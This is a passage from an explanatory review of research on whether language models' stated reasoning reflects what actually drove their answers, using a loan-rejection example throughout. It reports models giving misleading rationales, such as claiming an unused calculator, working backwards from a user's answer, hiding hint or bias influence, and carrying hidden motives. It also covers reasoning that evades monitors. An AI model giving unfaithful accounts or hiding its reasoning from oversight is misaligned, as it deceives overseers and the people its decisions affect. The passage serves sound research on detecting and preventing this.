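Motivated and aligned replies are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin also excluded any reply whose reasoning contained words such as "expert" or "hint".

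They trained one set of probes on the model's internal states just before its chain-of-thought began and another on the states at the end. For comparison, they had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, estimate from the whole exchange whether the hint had changed the answer. The early probes separated motivated from aligned replies about as well as GPT-5-nano did. The late probes did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The early probes were also tested on the harder task of separating motivated replies from all others, including resistant ones. Their ROC-AUC was 65% to 82%, where guessing gives 50%.

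The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of hint and question, while GPT-5-nano was given only instructions. A stronger or specially trained model might do better than GPT-5-nano.

I also suspect that the probes were partly detecting wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right without a hint, and each question is then run four times, with a hint to a different option each time. The hint matches the model's original answer in 100 runs, and that answer is right in 80 of them. In the other 300 runs, the hint points to the right answer only 20 times. If the model followed all 300 of these hints equally often, about 7% of motivated answers would be right, compared with 80% of aligned ones. A probe that detected only whether an answer was wrong, and did so perfectly, would then separate the two groups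 with a ROC-AUC of about 87%. Comparing motivated and aligned replies among wrong answers alone would help settle this. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave the difference between correct and misleading hints to future work.

The success of the early probes doesn't prove that the model had already chosen its answer. The internal states might show only that the model has little information about the question and that its answer is easily swayed, in which case the written reasoning could still be what changes it.

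Another experiment used a probe on one of Qwen's middle layers to identify which option the expert's hint favoured as the model answered general-knowledge questions. The probe was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, then rose to 95% at the end, although the text never mentioned the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also recover the hint from replies that didn't follow it, so finding the underwriter's recommendation in a model's internal states would not show that the recommendation decided Reyes's case.

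### Putting words to the internal states

A probe's score doesn't reveal what the probe detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to make the signal readable with a method called VERITAS. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. VERITAS has four steps:

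1. Take pairs of chains-of-thought on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. Run both through a model and average the differences between their internal states, separately for each layer and each fifth of the text.
2. Use the lens to find the words that best match the faithful side of each difference, such as "text", "provided" and "assess".
3. For a new chain-of-thought, measure how closely the internal states match those words, and how the match changes through the layers and the text.
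4. Use a logistic regression to turn these measurements into a probability that the chain is faithful.

The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Chains-of-thought about | Number | VERITAS | Better of two ordinary probes | LLM reading the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
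| Questions with a misleading hint (BonaFide) | 1,016 | 85.2% | 81.9% | 58.1% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 354 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 400 | 71.9% | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 389 | 76.8% | 72.6% | 57.1% |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 161 | 64.1% | 54.5% | 44.4% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, VERITAS averaged 73.7% and the LLM reader 50.2%.

The words suggest what rationalisation might look like. In faithful chains, the internal states stayed close to words about the context, such as "question" and "information", and later moved towards words about checking. In unfaithful chains, the context words faded early and words about explaining and reporting dominated. However, Wang and colleagues sorted the words into these groups by hand.

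They also compared how the internal states and the written text progressed. On the questions about misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths in faithful chains, particularly near the end. This comparison supports the idea behind VERITAS, but the detector scores only the internal states.

A more serious problem is that most of the chains came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B only read them afterwards. If GPT-4o-mini rejected Reyes because of her postcode but cited her debts, Qwen's internal states couldn't contain a record of that decision and could only reflect evidence of it in the text. On these chains, VERITAS is closer to a trained text classifier than to a direct check on the computation that produced the answer.

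The labels have a similar limitation. BonaFide contains only replies that followed a misleading hint, and it counts a chain as faithful if the text acknowledges the hint. The other four sets were labelled by expert annotators, who can't observe what drove a model's answer. The LLM readers were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them scored 42.5% on BonaFide, worse than guessing, although the task only required noticing whether the text disclosed the hint's influence. VERITAS's large lead over these readers is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a good one.

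When Wang and colleagues trained VERITAS on one of the last four sets and tested it on another, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. This was a fall from about 72% to 64%, which is a loss of roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The Jacobian lens that VERITAS uses may also improve. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that noisy positions in the text distort the averages behind the original lens. Their version filters out much of this noise and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

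### A calculation that ran backwards

Researchers can study the model that wrote the answer using attribution graphs, which Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses to detect wrong steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) read such graphs directly to work out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers.

They built the graphs much as in CRV, but grouped and labelled the features by hand and tested their interpretations by changing the same features in the original model. For example, when Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento.

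They then compared three pieces of written reasoning:

- Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it working out the square root of 64, which matched its written steps.
- Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.
- Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Claude taking the 4 from the user's message and dividing it by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine.

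The last reply appears to calculate forwards, from a cosine of 0.8 to an answer of 4. The same could happen when a judge adds up scores. If a note said Reyes's total should be 4, and the model had already given her 3 for job security, it could work back to a 1 for affordability and then write a reason for that score.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, so these features helped cause the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer. Claude's steps on the cosine problem then led to the new answer each time, but on the square root problem Claude always got 8. A lender could run this last test without access to the model's internal states by changing the total in the note. The graph also shows how the suggested answer shaped the steps.

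Such accounts are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those. Even these graphs explain only a small part of what the model did. They also don't show why Claude used the user's answer at all, because the method doesn't explain how the model decides which parts of the prompt to attend to. The researchers already suspected what they would find, but an auditor reviewing an ordinary loan decision might have no such suspicion.

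### Translating activity into text

Reading a graph takes expertise. *LatentQA* describes a tool that is easier to use, a second LLM trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. An auditor could ask it what the model associates with Reyes's address. Training it requires internal states paired with questions and answers. Nobody has a true description of what an internal state contains, so the researchers had to generate approximate descriptions.

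Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such descriptions. They train two copies of the model together. One copy turns an internal state into a few paragraphs of text. The other sees only this text and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The more accurate the rebuilt version, the higher the reward. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

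1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared distance of the original states from their mean).

A value of 1 would be perfect, and always guessing the average state would score 0. Their translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The translations can contain things the model doesn't write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the translations indicated that the model was aware of being tested. They did so in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the translator still identified the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

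The need for such tools is growing because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

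### How can anyone check the translation?

A translation is also written by a language model, so it could be as plausible and unfaithful as a rationale. Rebuilding the internal state from the translation is a useful but insufficient check. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, since the reward depends only on the rebuilt numbers and not on what the words mean to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training the copies on ordinary summaries and by penalising drift in later training. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the influence of a postcode could be in that part.

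An auditor can check some of a translation's claims against the prompt. One translation, for a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the details are often wrong while the general theme is right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. If a translation of the model's state for Reyes mentioned "a postcode with many defaults", an auditor could confirm that her file contains a postcode, but couldn't tell from the file whether the model had connected it with defaults.

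Researchers can also check the translations by changing the input. When the researchers rewrote artificial tests to look more realistic, the translations indicated awareness of a test less often, as they should have. In Reyes's case, the translation should stop mentioning defaults if the lender swaps her postcode for one with few defaults.

Other evidence can confirm a translation of a model's internal states. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the translations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

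None of these checks shows that the content of the translation affected the output. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a translation indicating that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to complete a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, rebuilt an internal state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a translation is wrong.

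### Removing a cause that the rationale leaves out

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed models' internal states to remove the effect of race and gender on hiring decisions. The models read real CVs, each given a name that suggested the applicant's race (Black or white) and gender, and decided whom to interview. All the prompts warned against discrimination, but when they also included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

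Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

To find the influence inside a model, Karvonen and Marks averaged its internal states over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference. This gives a direction u in the space of internal states that tracks race. They did the same for gender. Then, at every layer and every token, they replaced the internal state v with

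v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction, u has length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages for the two groups were 2 and 6, b would be 4. An applicant at 5.5 would move to 4, as would every other applicant, and the rest of the internal state would stay the same.

They applied this to four open-weight models. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black applicants by 11 points in one realistic setting. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 across all models and settings.

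Most of the models lost little general ability. Accuracy on the general-knowledge set MMLU fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2-27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3-12B. These figures don't measure whether the hiring decisions became more or less accurate, because nobody knew which applicants would have done the job well. In settings where the models had already shown little bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

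The edit also worked when the CVs gave no names but mentioned a college. The models favoured applicants connected with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. This preference alone wouldn't prove that race was the cause, because a college also signals prestige and location. But the edit reduced the preference, and Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction from separate artificial texts that mentioned race or implied it through names. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

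Karvonen and Marks examined the rationales of commercial models but edited the internal states of open-weight ones, so they didn't show within the same model that a cause was missing from the rationale and that removing it changed the decisions. The editing method doesn't depend on what the rationale mentions, so a lender with an open-weight model could examine its rationales and edit its internal states using the same loan files.

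The lender would first have to suspect the right cause, because to find a direction for postcodes it would need texts about applicants from areas with many defaults and from areas with few. The edit might also remove information that the lender wants the model to use, if the same direction carries information about income. And it would not make the model's rationales a more accurate account of its reasons, although Reyes would have less reason to worry about a postcode that no longer affected the verdict.

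## Can training make stated reasons more truthful, or less?

Training can make stated reasons more or less truthful, depending on what it rewards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual way to train a reasoning model as fine-tuning it on long chains-of-thought, then rewarding it for answers that a program can check. Neither stage rewards the model for reporting what led to its answer.

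Suppose a model rejects Dana Reyes because of her postcode, and the label for her case is also REJECT. The model gets the same reward for that verdict whether it cites her postcode or says that payments would be 45% of her income. If people then rate the whole reply, they will probably prefer the one that cites income, and training on their ratings will make such replies more common.

This puts more training pressure on the visible rationale than on the hidden chain-of-thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when rewards depend only on the final answer, the chain-of-thought only has to help the model reach it, so it can contain things that training would discourage in the reply, such as an intention to cheat. When a model reasons only because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning is part of the output that developers train to look helpful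 and harmless, so training discourages such content there too.

### Rewarding reasons that predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to reward truthful reasoning directly. They counted reasoning as faithful if it let a reader predict what the model would do with a different input. The main version of their method has five steps. The first happens once, and the other four repeat in every round of training:

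1. Add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion. The question without the cue is the counterfactual.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show another LLM, called the simulator, the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue. The simulator predicts the model's answer without the cue, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence outright. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
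5. Train the model to make the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

Suppose a note in Reyes's file recommends rejection, and the model rejects her with the note but approves her without it. If the model cites only the 45% in its reasoning, the simulator will wrongly expect it to reject her without the note too. If the model writes that it would have approved her but is following the note, the simulator will correctly predict the approval. The model can't succeed by blaming every note, because blaming one that made no difference would also mislead the simulator. The lender wouldn't need to know whether Reyes would have repaid, because the method checks the model only against its own decisions.

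Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on up to 1,000 questions at a time, each with two possible answers. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87% afterwards. It raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of the others. Their main measure combines the two kinds of success as

G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers cleared),

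so a simulator that never reported a cue would score 0. This measure rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Prompting worked much less well. Instructions to reason faithfully left Qwen3-235B 25 points behind the trained version, and more reasoning effort left gpt-oss-120b 35 points behind.

In one test case, a woman ate a donut her husband was saving, and the prompt included the user's opinion that this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the opinion but justified its agreement by calling the offence minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and that the answer was therefore "no". The answer was as deferential as before, but a reader could now see that it was based on the user's opinion.

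It isn't clear whether the trained model was reporting the old cause or had learned to argue for one answer and then defer, but the distinction matters little for predicting the verdict.

Without the rewriting step, rewards took more than ten hours to reach a level that they reached in two hours with it. They also lengthened the average chain-of-thought from 137 to 187 words, while the average with rewriting was 133. This is further evidence that models don't leave out hints simply for lack of room.

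#### Where the training didn't carry over

The trained model also disclosed kinds of cue that it hadn't seen in training, with a G-mean of 81%. But disclosure improved much less for cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an option and only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against one. A lender's model might therefore disclose a cue that says "reject" but not one that says "don't approve", even though the two amount to the same recommendation when there are only two possible verdicts.

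Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions instead of cues, for example a question with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the reasoning became more informative, while on the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. A model can disclose a cue in one sentence, but to help the simulator with a related question, it has to state a criterion that covers both questions. Rewriting succeeded almost every time with cues, and at best 70% to 80% of the time with related questions.

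Training on cues did not improve performance on related questions, and training on related questions did not improve performance on cues. A model that has learned to disclose notes in a file may therefore still fail to mention a postcode in its stated reasons.

### Training on the results of experiments

Cue tests use influences that researchers planted, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for influences that were already there. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and an investigating LLM flags unexpected behaviour. The investigating LLM then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

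In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. The input names had misled the model, since the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies when the investigator renamed the inputs a and b.

The system also found reasoning that gave the wrong cause for a choice. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, and chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining that it had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When it was last, the model picked it in only four of 30 replies. An LLM judge that ranks job applicants could also be swayed by the order of the list and give an equally sensible reason.

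#### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. In one version, the model receives its own reply and a proposed edit, and predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. After this training, both models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not included.

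The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. On new cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the replies. In a separate test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so a model's account of itself deserved no more trust in this test than an account from another model trained on the same experiments. Mayne and colleagues, however, did find a small advantage for self-explanation.

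#### Writing the whole explanation

In the other version, the model learns to write an explanation that lists the causes of its behaviour and the experiments that support them. This is closer to what Reyes would need, because a yes-or-no question helps only if someone already suspects the postcode. The results were mixed. Karvonen and colleagues asked the trained models why they had given an answer that agreed with a planted hint. The hint was either a user's opinion on a personal dispute or a cue in an exam question. The models blamed the hint this often:

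| | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made no difference | Exam cue changed the answer | Exam cue made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Qwen3-8B learned to blame the opinion whether or not the opinion mattered, so the first column of the table alone would wrongly suggest that it had become far more honest. The larger model learned to tell the two situations apart to some extent, but it wrongly blamed the hint in about three cases in ten. Most hint studies base their acknowledgement rates only on changed answers, which would not reveal this problem.

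Karvonen and colleagues then gave the explanations to five LLM observers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each observer predicted the effects of edits, first from the model's reply alone and then with the explanation as well. The models' explanations didn't help any observer before training. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest less accurate.

As a simplified example, suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 70% of the time, and observers always follow them. An observer that is right 55% of the time without help gains 15 percentage points, while one that is right 80% of the time loses 10. The strongest observers could already predict well from the reply, so an explanation had to be very accurate to help them. They could also work out what a specific explanation implied for a new case, which made their predictions worse when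 the explanation was wrong.

The training may have encouraged this overconfidence. The example explanations gave measured results, for instance that renaming both inputs made the model correct about 97% of the time. A trained model that writes in this style about a new case hasn't run any experiments, so its figures are guesses that look like measurements. But a plainer style, with a short paragraph instead of a full report, gave similar results, so the format can't be the whole problem. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of the examples to be partly wrong, because an LLM wrote them.

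If a trained model predicted that a different postcode would raise Reyes's chance of approval from 10% to 80%, an experienced loan officer might do better to ignore the prediction. Running her file with the other postcode would show whether it was right. Tools that read internal states were no substitute for this test, since none of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tried helped an observer predict the experiments' results.

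### When rewards reach the reasoning text

Training can also make stated reasons less truthful if a developer rewards reasoning for looking good. Suppose a lender penalises its model whenever the chain-of-thought mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the postcode, or by using it without mentioning it. If postcodes help predict the labels in the training data, ignoring them would reduce the model's reward for correct verdicts, but using them without mentioning them would not. The penalty may therefore train the model to leave postcodes out of its stated reasoning while still using them to reach verdicts.

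Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable and informative the reasoning is, and consider the results when they train and release models. They don't oppose all training on reasoning, and accept that some forms might improve safety enough to outweigh the lost information. But they warn that training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the chain-of-thought and the reply, so training the reply to please people can change the chain-of-thought too. Publishing the chain-of-thought might also backfire, because the developer would then have legal and reputational reasons to train it to look safe. This complicates the case for showing applicants like Reyes a model's full reasoning.

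OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of information in their reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage, and its policy is to avoid grading the reasoning. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern raised by the accident. This limited grading probably did little harm, but the evidence doesn't establish how much would be safe.

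Hase and Potts's method also rewards the reasoning text, but for helping an LLM simulator make accurate predictions rather than for looking good. A polished chain that hides the cue earns no reward if it leads the simulator to the wrong answer. The method's weakness is that a model could learn phrases that work only on that particular simulator.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by using no simulator or labels. It rewards a chain-of-thought for being informative about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. The reward should discourage reasoning unconnected to the verdict, but it gives less protection against omissions. A chain-of-thought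 that cites the figure of 45% of income and ends in a rejection is very informative about the verdict, even if the postcode led the model to write it.

### Models need to write less down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain-of-thought might reveal what a model is doing. The model may need to write out its reasoning, or it may tend to even when it doesn't need to. The need arises because, for each token, information passes once through a fixed series of layers, and the last layer's results can return to the first only through the token that the model writes. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text.

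Models can do increasingly long calculations without writing out their working. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was tested by AISI and, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

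Nobody has to train a model to hide its reasoning for this to happen. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain-of-thought when their original training has given them a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and at 0.5 it would be 2. Since lowering perplexity is the purpose of that training, better models will tend to need less written reasoning.

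Some design changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. Designs could go further and keep all reasoning in internal states. The experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

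#### Few judgements need many steps

Korbak and colleagues focus mainly on dangerous plans by AI agents, which often take a lot of reasoning, but most judgements take much less. Reyes's case needs one addition, one division and one comparison. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing anything can easily do those steps without writing too. Yu and colleagues found that answers depended little on written reasoning in tasks that even a small model could do without it. As models improve, this is likely to become true of more judging tasks. Checking a long proof or comparing many documents may still require written steps.

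Even when a model has to write out steps to reach a verdict, it may not have to write down the influence an auditor is looking for. The need for written steps therefore makes hidden arithmetic much less likely, but does less to prevent hidden bias. For example, a model could write out every step of a complicated affordability assessment and still use the applicant's postcode to decide how strictly to treat the result, because associating a postcode with unpaid debts takes no calculation.

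Longer reasoning can help. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that longer chains-of-thought are typically easier to monitor. But in Hase and Potts's experiment, more reasoning effort made little difference to how well gpt-oss-120b disclosed cues. In judging tasks, the truthfulness of a model's stated reasons therefore depends mostly on its tendency to disclose what influenced it. Training can strengthen that tendency, but so far the clearest gains are for cues like those in the training data. A lender that wanted its model to disclose the effect of postcodes would have to include postcodes in the training, then check that the model didn't start citing them when they had made no difference.
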